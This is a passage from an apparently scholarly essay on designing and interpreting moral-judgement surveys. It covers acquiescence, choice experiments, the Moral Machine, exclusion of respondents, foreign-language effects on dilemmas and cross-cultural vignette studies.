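A moral question needs the same kind of testing, and the simplest method is to ask people to repeat the question in their own words before they answer. Simplifying a question also requires care, because it can change the meaning. "Do you keep your promises?" is easier to read than "Is it important to keep promises?", but it asks about conduct, and someone who often breaks promises may still firmly believe in keeping them.

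### Saying yes and choosing the last option

Simplifying a question often means turning it into a yes-no question, which increases the risk of acquiescence. The obvious alternative is an either-or question, such as "Is it important to keep a promise, or doesn't it matter?" In early work with people with intellectual disabilities, Carol Sigelman and colleagues compared the two forms and found that respondents tended to acquiesce to yes-no questions and to pick the last option in either-or questions.

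Suppose these habits affect a survey of 100 people, of whom 60 think that promises are important, 20 think they are not, and 20 have not understood the question. If the question is "Is it important to keep a promise?", the 20 who have not understood say yes, and the total answering "important" is 80. If it is an either-or question, they pick the last option, so the total is 80 when "important" comes last and 60 when it comes first. People still guess when they answer an either-or question, but a researcher can swap the order of the options for half the respondents and see how much the total changes, without changing what she asks.

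Yes-no questions are harder to reverse. The researcher might add, "Is it all right to break a promise to a friend?" and treat anyone who says yes to both the original question and this one as acquiescent. But Marta could sincerely say yes to both. She thinks promises matter a great deal, and she once broke one because a friend was in danger.

Printed options should also help with the second habit, since people don't have to remember the first option while listening to the next. In *Effect of Indoor Climbing on Occupational Self-Efficacy and Employability*, a trial with people with intellectual disabilities, the interviewers showed "yes", "somewhat" and "no" on separate cards before they began. The middle card lets people avoid agreeing completely, though those who are unsure what the question means may also choose it.

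Researchers disagree about how common acquiescence is and what causes it. Mark Rapley and Charles Antaki analysed the conversation in recorded interviews in 1996 and argued that much of respondents' apparent submissiveness comes from the interview itself, for example when an interviewer keeps repeating a question after getting a good answer. In a 2002 review, Mick Finlay and Evanthia Lyons also doubted that a wish to please fully explained acquiescence, and pointed to questions that were too complicated or hard to understand. On this view, a high rate of yes-saying is at least partly a sign of bad questions, and researchers should fix those before they discount anyone's answers.

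Tuffrey‐Wijne and colleagues tried to make disagreement easier. They applauded anyone who admitted not knowing something or disagreed with everyone else, and facilitators sometimes deliberately presented opposing views. The facilitators also shared their own opinions and reacted to what people said, against the usual advice to stay neutral. This probably helped nervous people speak, but it also let participants know what the facilitators thought, and the team had found that people in such groups often want to fit in. Each participant also had a supporter beside her, and another study in Kooijmans's thesis found that assistance can bias answers.

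### When the picture suggests the answer

The faces on the boxes may also have influenced people's answers. A person who doesn't want to discuss her funeral has to put the card in a box with a sad face, even if refusing doesn't upset her. Another may put it there because funerals are sad, although she would be glad to talk about hers. Some of the practice questions could have encouraged this confusion, because participants sorted things they liked or disliked, such as pizza and spiders, before moving on to what they wanted to decide for themselves. Anyone who kept using the boxes for likes and dislikes would have been answering whether they liked funerals instead of whether they wanted to discuss their own.

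The faces would be a bigger problem with a moral question. If the card shows a man breaking a promise to his friend so that he can take an injured child to hospital, the sad face fits the friend's disappointment and the child's injury whether or not the man did the right thing. Words such as "right" and "wrong" would be clearer for people who can read them, and an interviewer can read them out for those who can't. The interviewer can also include a practice card on which the feeling and the judgement differ, such as one about owning up to breaking a window, which most people dislike doing but still think is right.

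The picture on the card can suggest an answer in the same way. If the friend who is waiting looks old and cold, breaking the promise seems worse than if she is a young woman looking at her phone. Designers can find out what a picture conveys by showing it to people without the question. O'Dwyer and colleagues worked with a British design service that does this with groups of adults with learning disabilities. Its staff ask them what an image means to them and what picture would express a given idea. For a moral question, designers would also need to ask whether anyone in the picture seems to be behaving badly. If most people say yes before they have heard the question, the picture is suggesting an answer.

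Participants can also make the pictures themselves. *Don't assume, ask!* describes a related focus group in which researchers invited people with intellectual disabilities from minoritised ethnic groups to draw a funeral. Participants who draw their own pictures can't copy an answer from the researcher's picture, but someone still has to ask them what they have drawn.

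## Choosing between scenarios instead of giving reasons

Marta can put a promise card under "important", but that doesn't show what she minds about a broken promise. An interviewer could find out without asking for a reason, by describing pairs of broken promises and asking which one in each pair is worse. If Marta nearly always picks the one in which the friend had a long wait, the waiting evidently matters to her, even if she could never have said so.

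A choice experiment turns this idea into a survey. Both options stay in view, so it should require less memory than the recorded stories in Langdon and colleagues' study, which many of the men could not follow. Most research on whether people can manage the task concerns health care and support services, so it applies to moral views only by analogy.

### How choices become weights

The researcher starts by listing features that might matter and gives each one at least two levels. For broken promises, the list might look like this.

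| Feature | One level | The other level |
|---|---|---|
| How long the friend waited | Ten minutes | Two hours |
| Whether the person phoned to warn her | Phoned | Did not phone |
| Why the person broke the promise | To take an injured child to hospital | To watch television |

These levels combine into eight broken promises, which make 28 possible pairs. That is too many for most people, so each respondent judges a selection. In the health studies that Pearce and colleagues reviewed, people made 11 choices on average, between options with about six features each.

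The researcher then looks for the weights that best reproduce everyone's choices. Adding up the weights of a case's levels gives its score, *V*, which in this example measures how bad it is. People are not perfectly consistent, so a higher score only makes a case more likely to be the one they call worse. The logit formula gives the probability:

$$P(\text{A is worse}) = \frac{e^{V_A}}{e^{V_A} + e^{V_B}}$$

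Here *e* is a constant, about 2.718. The probability is 50% if the two scores are equal, 73% if A scores one point higher, and 88% if A scores two points higher.

The researcher can also work backwards from choices to weights. Suppose two cases differ only in the length of the wait, and 73% of people call the two-hour wait worse. The weight of the longer wait is then the natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27, which is 1.0. If 88% think television is a worse reason than the injured child, its weight is 2.0, and if 62% think it worse not to phone, that weight is 0.5. (In practice, software estimates all the weights together from pairs that differ in several ways.)

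The formula can also be applied to a pair of cases that nobody has judged. In case A, the friend waits two hours without a phone call because of the injured child, so the score is 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5. In case B, she gets a call and waits ten minutes, but the reason is television, so the score is 2.0. The formula predicts that 62% of people will call B worse. The scores show, without anyone having to explain it, that a selfish reason matters more to this group than the long wait and the missing phone call combined.

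Guessing makes the weights look smaller than they are, which is a problem when some respondents read poorly. Suppose half the respondents do not follow the task and choose at random. The 73% falls to about 62% and the 88% to 69%, so the weights shrink from 1.0 and 2.0 to about 0.5 and 0.8, and the group seems to care less about every feature. A researcher who compared the weights of good and poor readers could easily conclude that the poor readers had weaker moral convictions, when they only had more trouble with the form. Comparing features within one group is safer, since the reason still counts for much more than the wait.

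The formula also works only if, for each person, enough of one feature can make up for another. Economists call this assumption continuity. Someone who always calls the two-hour wait worse, whatever else is in the pair, has no finite weight for waiting. When the researcher pools everyone's answers, that person's absolute rule only raises the average weight for waiting.

### Trying it with people who have intellectual disabilities

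In *Using discrete choice experiments to elicit the service preferences of people* (2021), Hutchinson, Milte and colleagues tested the method with 18 Australian adults with mild intellectual disability. Participants chose repeatedly between two imaginary service providers, each offering a mix of services such as help finding and keeping a job. Each service came at one of four levels: none, online, in a group, or one to one. The researchers used simple English and picture symbols, and asked people to think aloud as they chose.

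Sixteen of the 18 participants finished. Some weighed the options against their own goals, while others ignored some of the services or levels, a shortcut that Hutchinson and colleagues note is common in the general population too. Participants' comments are better evidence than the completion rate, but they require speech, so this check is hardest to use with the people who most need to choose instead of talk. The questions were also about what people wanted for themselves, which is usually more familiar than a stranger's dilemma.

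Hutchinson and colleagues suggest trying best-worst scaling, in which people pick the best and the worst item from a set, but it may not be any easier. Pearce and colleagues describe an interview study on genetic testing in which people reported more difficulty with a best-worst task than with ordinary choices, and a larger survey that found no significant difference.

Another approach is to simplify the task, as Turner, Taylor and colleagues did for people with dementia in *Developing an Accessible Discrete Choice Survey to Identify Supportive Care Preferences*. They drew up a list of 12 features of supportive care from 79 interview transcripts, then cut it to three. They added icons, kept one of the three features the same for both options in each choice, and always offered assisted living as one of the options. In think-aloud sessions, seven people with dementia or their care partners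 understood the resulting survey.

The researcher who chooses which details to include in the scenarios also limits what respondents can express. If she drops the phone call from the survey of promises, someone who cares mainly about being warned will seem to have no clear view, or will fill in the missing fact for herself. Turner and colleagues used interviews to help them choose what to keep. A researcher who relies on her own idea of what matters in a promise may learn only how people rank the reasons she thought of, and miss the reasons they actually have.

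### What people say while they choose

Veldwijk, Determann and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring how individuals complete the choice tasks in a discrete choice experiment*, listened to 70 Dutch people think aloud as they each made four choices. Half were parents, about 30 years old on average, choosing between vaccines against rotavirus, a stomach infection. The other half were men, aged 68 on average, choosing between screening programmes for prostate cancer. Every option had five features, including risks. Afterwards, the researchers asked people to explain the risks and use them in a simple calculation, such as how many of 1,000 exposed children will stay well if a vaccine is 95% effective.

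The table compares people with a university-level degree to those without one.

| | Parents without a degree (16) | Parents with a degree (19) | Older men without a degree (17) | Older men with a degree (18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave at least three features as reasons | 81% | 100% | 71% | 83% |
| Traded features off against each other | 56% | 74% | 35% | 44% |
| Explained the risk as the survey defined it | 13% | 26% | 12% | 22% |
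| Did the sum correctly | 56% | 95% | 82% | 94% |

(The risk is vaccine effectiveness for the parents and unnecessary treatment for the men. For the parents' sum, the published breakdown by education gives 19% and 53%, which cannot produce the overall 77% that Veldwijk and colleagues report. The 56% and 95% printed for a different item do produce it, so the paper has probably swapped two rows.)

The researchers also gave the older men a short test of health literacy. Men who scored low were less likely than men who scored high to trade features off (33% against 47%) or explain the risk (7% against 21%), and they did worse at the sum (80% against 95%). But a slightly larger share of them gave three or more features as reasons (80% against 74%). Fifteen men scored low and 19 scored high, so the 33% and 47% are five and nine men. Veldwijk and colleagues say that their samples are too small for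 statistical tests, and the pattern is suggestive at best.

Few people in any group could repeat the official definition of a risk, but many understood it well enough to choose. More than half the parents sensibly described vaccine effectiveness as how well a vaccine works. Misunderstandings about side effects were more damaging. The survey asked about one rare bowel condition, but about half the parents also thought of other effects, such as fever or even death. Their choices would give side effects too much weight, because they were avoiding something worse than the survey described. Marta would do much the same with the promises, reading "two hours" and picturing her friend outside the hospital in the cold.

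Sixteen of the 70 people consistently based their choices on fewer than three features. Nine said that only those features mattered to them. The other seven said that they found it hard to compare so many features at once or did not understand some of them. From their choices alone, all 16 would have looked much the same, even though the seven may not have been expressing a moral view.

The problem may be larger than these figures suggest. The study included only people who had already completed one of the surveys and volunteered for more research, so it missed anyone who had given up the first time. An interviewer was also listening, in person or by telephone, so people probably tried harder than they would have alone.

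### How seldom researchers check

Ordinary choice experiments have no interviewer to notice a question like that one. In *The Evolving Landscape of Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics*, Nouwens, Marceta and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,279 health studies from 2018 to 2023. Most of the recent ones were online. They complained that researchers too often overlook tests of validity. According to de Ruijter, van Exel and Mouter (2026), in *It should be relevant, reliable and feasible*, the review found that only 2% of the studies tried to understand people's responses.

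The true rate of checking may be higher, because researchers do not publish everything they ask. Pearce's *How are debriefing questions used in health discrete choice experiments?* surveyed researchers online and found that over half asked respondents about the task afterwards, but many did not analyse, use or report the answers. When the answers are not reported, readers of the study cannot tell whether the respondents understood the task.

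Pearce and colleagues' review included only studies that considered understanding in some way, and even these were often vague. Of 52 ordinary choice experiments, not counting studies of the method itself, 18 relied on trying out the survey beforehand, and seven of those did not report what they had learned. Another 22 put a test into the survey, eight did both, and four only mentioned understanding in their discussion. One of the four argued that doctors who had left no answers blank must have understood the issues. But complete answers are not evidence of understanding when the survey requires them, as in *Eliciting preferences for outpatient care experiences in Hungary*, where all 1,000 respondents finished the compulsory choices.

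Asking people whether they understood is not much better. All the older men in Veldwijk and colleagues' study rated their own health literacy as adequate, but 44% of them scored low on the test. De Ruijter and colleagues wrote 13 statements for rating how clear, relevant and manageable a choice experiment is, and tried them on 1,020 Dutch adults after a survey about pandemic measures. Less educated people gave the survey higher ratings. They may have found it better, or they may have misread questions without noticing and so had no reason to rate it lower.

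### The Moral Machine

The best-known moral choice task of this kind is an online game about self-driving cars. A car is about to kill someone, and the player sees pictures of two outcomes and clicks on the one the car should choose. For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) gathered 40 million decisions this way, in ten languages, from millions of people in 233 countries and territories. The potential victims included old people, a pregnant woman, criminals, homeless people and business executives. Vice reported that players generally preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

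Players of the game did not have to write, speak to a stranger or defend their choices, and they could take in much of each dilemma at a glance. The game also produced enough data for the researchers to compare countries and vary many features of the dilemmas, which would have been impossible with interviews.

But the pictures limited the dilemmas to features that a picture can show. An icon can show that someone is old or that three people are crossing the road, but it can't easily show that one of them trusted the driver or that the passenger had promised to drive carefully. A designer who wants a game that works without much reading will tend to choose dilemmas about visible characteristics, and the results may give the impression that morality is largely about whom to save.

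Players also could not say whether a feature ought to count. Someone who thinks it monstrous for a car to choose between a homeless person and an executive still has to click on one of them. If she chooses by some other feature, or at random, her weight for social status comes out near zero. A player who did not understand the pictures would get the same weight, so the weight cannot distinguish a strong conviction that status must never matter from confusion.

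Researchers can't tell a player's reason from a single click either. One player may save a child because she has more years ahead of her, and another because children are innocent. Both save the child, but they may disagree about whether to save a man of 30 or a man of 60. A researcher could separate these two reasons with well-chosen pairs, but only if she had thought of both.

The players were people who happened to find the game and wanted to play it. This excluded people who had no internet access, read none of the ten languages, or could not see the pictures. Coverage was also very uneven. MIT News reported at least 100 responses from each of 130 countries, which leaves about 100 countries and territories with fewer. The game did not record the objections of people who found it offensive and closed the page. Forty million decisions make chance errors tiny, but the results still lack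 the views of people who never played.

### Throwing out answers

Researchers want to remove respondents who click through a survey without reading it. An attention check is an instruction to tick a particular box, and anyone who ticks another has presumably not read it. A comprehension check is a short quiz on the material. Researchers also test for "irrational" choices by repeating a pair of scenarios or by including an option that is worse in every respect, which economists call a dominated option.

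These checks can catch careless respondents, but all of them can also flag people who have trouble reading. Someone who finds reading tiring may skip an instruction buried in a long paragraph and still think hard about every choice. A quiz has the same problem if its questions are harder to read than the survey.

Another problem with tests for irrationality is that the researcher has to decide in advance what a reasonable person could prefer. Suppose two scenarios describe the same broken promise, except that in one the person phoned to say she was staying in to watch television. The researcher expects everyone to say that breaking the promise without phoning is worse. But a respondent might think the call was insulting and made things worse, and he would fail the test despite having a good reason for his answer.

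Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, argue against removing people because their answers seem irrational. Some of these answers may reflect valid preferences, though Lancsar and Louviere do not claim that all of them do. Removing people may also make the sample less representative and leave less data for estimating the weights. It may also be unnecessary, since the standard model already allows for some inconsistency.

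In *Guidance or Misdirection?* (Genie, Reed and Ozdemir, 2026), 626 heart failure patients chose between two medical devices and no device. Both devices carried risks and had no benefit, yet 340 patients (54%) picked one. The researchers told half of these patients that their device offered no improvement and could harm them, then let them choose again. Of those 170, 71% still wanted a device.

It seems unlikely that so many people misunderstood a plain warning. Healthcare Economist's *Respondent selection of dominated choices in discrete choice experiments* (2026) suggests that patients who believed in devices may have assumed benefits that the survey did not mention. It also cites earlier research in which only 10 to 20% of people chose dominated options, so the label "No Device" may have put many patients off. Similarly, the students who condemned Julie and Mark refused to believe that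 the incest was harmless. In both cases, people answered according to their own beliefs about the world instead of the scenario the researcher had described.

Patients who received the warning also became more likely to choose "No Device" in the remaining questions, and their choices became 25% less consistent overall. Genie and colleagues think people may take such feedback as a hint about the correct answer, and prefer to train respondents before the survey starts. This would be a serious fault in a moral survey, because respondents who are told that their choice makes no sense learn what the researcher thinks and may decide to agree.

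Excluding respondents who will not trade one feature against another probably removes a larger share of less educated people. In a large British survey about out-of-hours doctors, Scott (2002), in *Identifying and analysing dominant preferences in discrete choice experiments*, found that 45% of respondents seemed to decide by a single feature. Some of them did not rank that feature as the most important, so they may have been using it as a shortcut. Veldwijk and colleagues cite the study as evidence that less educated people decide this way more often. Excluding everyone who does so also removes those who really do care most about that one feature.

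In Pearce and colleagues' review, 22 studies relied on a test within the survey, and 14 of them used the results to exclude people. However, the reviewers add that researchers rarely exclude people in their main analysis.

### What an exclusion rule can do to a result

Suppose we ask 1,000 people whether it is ever right to break a promise to a friend. Of the 800 who read well, half (400) say yes. Of the 200 with low literacy, 80% (160) think it can be right. True support is 560 people, or 56%.

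A tenth of the good readers fail the survey's comprehension check, and so do half of the people with low literacy. In both groups, those who fail hold the same mixture of views as those who pass. The researcher can remove everyone who failed, or keep them all and accept that the 100 low-literacy people who failed were guessing.

| | People counted | Saying yes | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people actually think | 1,000 | 400 + 160 | 56.0% |
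| Remove everyone who failed | 820 | 360 + 80 | 53.7% |
| Keep everyone, including the guessers | 1,000 | 400 + 80 + 50 | 53.0% |

Removing people and keeping them both move the result towards what the good readers think. Removing them shrinks the low-literacy group from 20% of the sample to 12%. Keeping them preserves the group's size but makes its support appear to be 65% instead of 80%.

Researchers often run the analysis both ways and are reassured when the results agree. Here the results would agree to within a percentage point, but both would be off by two or three points. Errors of that size are within the usual margin of chance error for a survey of 1,000 people, which is about three points. A larger sample would shrink that margin but not these errors.

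The guessers might also guess unevenly. If all 100 picked the last option and that option was "no", support would fall to 48%, and the survey would wrongly show a majority against. Changing the order of the options for half the respondents would bring support back only to 53%.

A statistician could restore the original proportions by doubling the weight of each low-literacy person who passed and slightly increasing the weight of the good readers who passed. In this example, that brings support back to exactly 56%, because those who failed think like those who passed. But if 90% of the low-literacy people who failed would have said yes, compared with 70% of those who passed, the corrected figure would be 54%, while true support would still be 56%. The correction also requires a measure of literacy, which many surveys lack.

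A format that let all 200 people understand the question would recover the 56% without any such assumption. Veldwijk and colleagues recommend having a researcher present to explain the task, and letting people who answer online hear explanations and replay them. *A study protocol for quantifying patient preferences in neuromuscular disorders* describes a plan to teach the task in narrated lessons of about five minutes and then assess comprehension. A researcher who does this can explain the task again to anyone who fails the check.

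### Reasons and refusals

The main objection to choice experiments is that a forced choice hides people's reasons and doesn't let them refuse to choose. For example, American law exempted conscientious objectors from the draft only if they opposed all wars. If a draft board had shown Stanley Gruca, a conscientious objector, ten pairs of wars and made him say which war in each pair was more justified, his answers would have suggested that he objected to only some wars.

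Defenders can reply that life also forces choices. A juror has to convict or acquit, and a car heading for two groups of people will hit one of them. This is a good reply when the survey is about such a decision. But a person who chooses between two options because she has no others may not approve of either, so a report that "most people think the car should hit the old man" goes beyond what the players' answers show.

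Another reply is that patterns of choice are better evidence of people's reasons than what they say. This is partly true, particularly for Marta, who wrote "because its right" even though she had a good reason. Her choices would show that waiting mattered to her. But her reason was that a promise stops the friend from looking for other help, and her choices would show this only if the scenarios included a pair in which one friend had other help available and the other did not.

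Refusals are easier to accommodate, because the researcher can add an option to choose neither. *Modelling non-demanders in discrete choice experiments* argues for this in health care, where experiments should reflect that patients can turn down everything on offer. Tired or confused people can also use the option to avoid choosing between the scenarios, and Pearce and colleagues list frequent use of it as a possible result of difficult questions. People may also overlook it. In the screening survey in Veldwijk and colleagues' study, men could choose no screening, and 43% read that option aloud in the first task but only 9% in the fourth, though they may just have remembered it, since it never changed.

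"Neither" can mean that both acts are equally bad, that the person can't decide, or that nobody should make such a choice. Separate buttons for these answers would distinguish a principled refusal from a confused one, but would give people more to read. A few people may refuse to consider an invented case at all. One of the older men did this, saying that he had his blood tested every year and so could only choose a programme that tested every year.

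The simplest solution is to combine choosing with giving reasons. Everyone makes the choices, and afterwards an interviewer goes back to one or two pairs of scenarios and asks what made the difference, accepting a few words, pointing or no answer. The choices still count if the person cannot explain them, but the interviewer may learn from an explanation that the person based a choice on something that was not in the survey.

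## Translating moral questions

Experiments with bilingual people cast doubt on the assumption that respondents who understand a question will give the same answer in a second language as in their first. Survey researchers often make this assumption, while accepting that respondents may misunderstand an occasional word. Anyone who compares the Moral Machine's results between countries has to assume something similar, that players would have made the same choices in any of the ten languages it was available in.

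### Pushing the man in a foreign language

In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) asked people whether they would push a man off a footbridge to save five others. Their first experiment had 317 participants in the United States, Korea, France and Israel, who were about 21 on average and had started learning the foreign language at about 14. Each participant was randomly given the dilemma in either their native language or the foreign one. In the native language, 20% said they would push the man, compared with 33% in the foreign language. In a second experiment, with 725 students, the figures were 18% and 44%.

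The second experiment included native Spanish speakers who had learned English and native English speakers who had learned Spanish. The table shows how many chose to push.

| | Native readers | Foreign readers |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish text | 19% | 40% |
| English text | 18% | 47% |

This design rules out a bad translation as the explanation. If the Spanish text had made pushing sound gentler, native Spanish speakers would have been more willing to push too.

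Guessing is another possible explanation, since random answers pull any percentage towards 50. About 81% of the foreign-language readers would have had to guess to turn 18% into 44%. The students also judged the milder "switch" version, in which someone diverts the trolley onto a track where it kills one man. That much guessing would have lowered support for flipping the switch from 81% to about 56%, but support among foreign-language readers was 80%.

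In Costa and colleagues' second experiment, everyone in a classroom used the same language, so differences between classes could explain part of the difference between languages. They also excluded people who had not understood the dilemma well enough, including 41 from the first experiment. This was sensible for their purpose, but people who struggle with the language are the ones who most need a translation, and the results provide little evidence about them.

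### Why the answers change

Costa and colleagues think a foreign language carries less emotion, which makes the thought of pushing someone less upsetting. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, tested this by asking 152 Chinese students how upset, worried and sad the dilemmas made them. Students who read them in English reported less distress (4.9 compared with 5.4 on a seven-point scale). They were less distressed by both dilemmas, but their judgements differed only on the footbridge, and the difference in distress did not account for this. The evidence isn't decisive, because the students rated their feelings after they had answered.

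Another theory is that a foreign language slows people down and makes them think harder. In Costa and colleagues' second experiment, some students also tried three reasoning puzzles, and 60% of those using a foreign language solved at least one, compared with 47% of those using their native language. However, *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026) cites other studies that found no difference on such puzzles. The experiments on extra time also count against this theory, since making people wait had little effect on their verdicts.

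Geipel and colleagues suggest that moral rules come to mind less easily in a foreign language. Parents teach children these rules in their native language, mostly by telling them what not to do, and people recall memories better in the language they formed them in. Pushing people breaks a familiar rule, but flipping switches doesn't. To test other cases, they gave 72 native German speakers a story about a person short of money who finds a rich person's wallet. Those who read it in English were slightly more lenient about keeping the cash (2.4 compared with 1.9 on a scale where 1 means forbidden and 4 permissible).

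A foreign language may make people more lenient about breaking rules in general. The wallet result fits this explanation better than the idea that a foreign language makes people care more about the greater good, because the finder keeps the money for himself. But the sample was small, and the psychologists found no clear effect of language on responses to a story about smothering a crying baby to save a group in hiding.

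Białek, Milczarski and colleagues (2025), in *Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral*, suggest that a foreign language weakens both the aversion to harm and the wish to save lives. In their example, which uses invented numbers, the aversion to pushing the man has a strength of 10 and the wish to save the five has a strength of 8. If a foreign language weakens each by a quarter, they fall to 7.5 and 6. The gap shrinks from 2 to 1.5, so more people push. In the switch case, both start at 8 and fall to 6, so the balance stays the same. On this account, people answering in a foreign language are less moved by everything in the story, which does not mean they reason better.

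Poor comprehension may also contribute. In Costa and colleagues' study, the shift was 32 percentage points among students who rated their foreign language below average and 20 points among the rest. Kirova, Tang and Conway (2023), in *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?*, also conclude from a study of Russian speakers that proficiency and comprehension matter. But more proficient speakers may also be more emotionally attached to the language, so a link with proficiency does not establish that poor comprehension causes the shift.

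Regional languages help separate these explanations, since people learn them in infancy and understand them well. *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* (2024) reports that regional languages, like foreign ones, make people less inclined to follow a rule against harm. According to Hu and colleagues, an earlier study found that emotional responses were just as strong in Venetian as in Italian. If so, neither weak emotion nor poor comprehension can fully explain the shift, and where people learned and used a language may matter more. The explanation based on access to rules fits most of this evidence, although nobody has tested it as directly as the emotional explanation.

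### How large the effect is

Later studies suggest that the effect is smaller than Costa and colleagues found. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 46 samples totalling 9,672 people. The average effect was g = 0.23, rising to 0.32 in dilemmas like the footbridge. By a standard conversion, an effect of 0.32 would raise the share who push from 20% to about 31%. The effect on judgements of everyday conduct was 0.12 and not statistically significant. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, cites a meta-analysis that found an even smaller effect in dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim.

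The effect on decisions did not appear in the latest experiments, by Hu and colleagues, where participants using Spanish made much the same decisions as those using English. The researchers planned two studies, each with about 140 native English speakers in the United States who were fluent in Spanish. Participants answered each dilemma immediately, rated how certain they felt, and then answered again with as much time as they wanted. In the first study, those using Spanish took longer to decide, felt less certain and changed their answers more often. In the second, the results for confidence were more mixed and depended on their proficiency and the type of dilemma.

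Results for people who grew up with two languages are also mixed. *Meanness trumps language* (Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues, 2023) found no effect of language among 52 students who had spoken both Catalan and Spanish from an early age, but *Moral Judgement in Early Bilinguals* (2018) reports that answers depended on which language was dominant. The type of question matters too. Universidad Nebrija's *How speaking in a second language directly affects your moral judgement* describes a study of 160 Spanish-English bilinguals who were asked about two realistic situations. Language affected their answers about reporting a best friend's crime to the police, but not about confessing to a partner that they had cheated.

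Offering people a survey in their first language is therefore likely to affect some of their answers as well as their comfort. If 300 of 1,000 respondents switched languages and the footbridge effect was of average size, overall support for pushing would change by about three percentage points. Answers to a question about ordinary promises might not change at all.

When a person's answers differ between languages, it isn't obvious which one is their own view. The uncertainty and changes of mind in Hu and colleagues' first study are a reason to prefer the first language, at least for people who use it every day. But an immigrant who has worked, married and raised children in her second language may have formed many of her moral views in it. The fairest policy is to let people choose, record which language they used, and ask some of them again in the other one. Comparing those who chose each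 language would not isolate the effect of language, because the two groups probably differ in other ways.

### How to check a translation

In a careful translation project, two people translate the questions independently. A team then compares their versions line by line, settles disagreements and writes down its reasons. Interviewers try the translation on people like the intended respondents and ask them to repeat each question in their own words, as in the tests of simplified questionnaires. Once enough people have answered, a statistician looks for questions that people with otherwise similar views answer differently in the two languages.

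Many studies rely mainly on back-translation, in which someone translates the text back into the original language so that the researchers can compare the two versions. This catches plain mistakes but can miss problems that only a reader would notice. For example, a back-translator may correctly translate a word as "trolley" even though it makes most respondents picture a shopping cart.

Checking translations matters especially when researchers are studying the effect of language itself. Białek and colleagues interviewed 103 Tanzanians whose native language was Chagga. Each person heard two stories, in either Chagga or Swahili, about a man who sacrificed one villager to save five from a wildebeest stampede. On ten-point scales, those who heard the stories in Swahili rated the man about one point more moral and one point braver. One local interpreter made the translations, and nobody independently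 checked them. If the Swahili version described the man's action more gently, that would produce the same result. Two independent translations into each language would have helped rule this out.

Some moral words have no close counterpart in other languages. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) discusses a study by the anthropologists Rita Astuti and Maurice Bloch in Madagascar, where people connect incest with *loza*, roughly "calamity". People there believe that incest brings failed crops, accidents and the deaths of children, even if the couple did not know they were related. Innocent people must then share the cost of a ritual to repair the harm.

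Suppose a translator puts the question "Is it wrong if the couple did not know?" into Malagasy. If he uses *loza* for "wrong", people will say yes, and a foreign researcher may conclude that they blame the couple for an honest mistake. But *loza* describes the act's consequences, so their answer may have nothing to do with blame. The same people clearly distinguished accidents from deliberate acts when someone broke a neighbour's bucket or killed his chicken. An accident called for an apology and compensation, while a deliberate act led to a village assembly and punitive damages. A better translation would ask separately whether harm will follow, whether the couple should have known, and whether they deserve punishment.

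A statistical check might detect such a problem if the survey has several related questions. Imagine six questions about promises, and consider only people who answer "very important" to four of the first five. If 80% of the Spanish speakers in this group give the same answer to the sixth, but only 50% of the Polish speakers do, the Polish wording of that question should be rechecked. The wording may be fine, though, because Polish speakers may care less about that kind of promise. The check will also miss a translation that makes all six questions sound harsher, because the questions will remain consistent with one another.

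Researchers can also give both versions to bilingual people, but someone may answer differently in her second language even if the translation is perfect. To correct for this, they can recruit native speakers of each language and compare how both groups answer each version, as Costa and colleagues did in their second experiment.

### Stories told aloud in ten societies

Spoken stories let researchers include people who cannot read. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, presented them to 322 people in ten societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders, small farmers and residents of Los Angeles. The stories were about theft, hitting someone, poisoning a well and breaking a food taboo. In one version of the theft story, a man deliberately takes someone else's bag, and in another he mistakes it for his own.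 Each listener heard four stories and judged how bad the act was, whether the man had acted on purpose, whether he deserved punishment or reward, and what others would think of him.

Across all the societies, the odds of a verdict one step harsher were about five times as high when the act was intentional or motivated. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and in Storozhnitsa, a rural Western community. The Himba and people on the Fijian island of Yasawa showed no significant overall effect. But virtually every society excused hitting someone in self-defence or to reach a bucket needed to put out a fire. No society excused a man who hit someone because he sincerely believed that hitting weak people was good for them.

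The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that the answers revealed much about moral judgement. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, published in Cognition and Culture, he suggested that Yasawans might have thought it proper to point to the middle of the scale every time. He also noted that the story about theft involved strangers, while Yasawans nearly all know one another and find it more acceptable to steal from a tourist resort than from a fellow villager. Clark Barrett conceded in reply that differences in interpretation might explain some or even all of the variation.

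Sperber's suggestion about the scale cannot explain all the Yasawan answers, since Yasawans did judge self-defence more mildly than other violence. His point about strangers is harder to answer. Barrett and colleagues tried to keep the stories as comparable as possible, but a story about a stranger's bag may raise different questions in a village than in a city. Using the same words therefore does not guarantee that a story measures the same thing in both places.

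Barrett and Saxe later argued against ranking whole societies by how much they care about intentions. In the 2016 data, differences in how each society judged particular stories explained about twice as much variation as differences in how much weight they gave intention overall. They also describe an experiment that prompted people to focus on a character's thoughts before judging him. The prompt influenced Yasawans more than it influenced Indo-Fijians or North Americans. This suggests that Yasawans could consider a character's thoughts, and that a small change in the format affected how much they did so.

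Researchers can also change the story so that it makes sense locally. Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, studied a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito people in Nicaragua. Using pictures, they told some participants about a trolley and others about a cattle stampede, which a man could divert with a gate or stop by pushing someone off a fence. In the first study, 78% would push the man in the trolley story and 62% in the stampede story, but the samples were too small to establish a difference between the versions.

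The villagers' comments are more informative than the percentages. Most of those who commented said that one death was better than five, but some gave reasons a city-dweller might not think of. One person said that burying five people would take a lot of work. Another said that the Mayangna were few in number, so five deaths would be a lot. Winking and Koster did not ask for reasons, but about 86% of participants in the second study offered a comment at least once.

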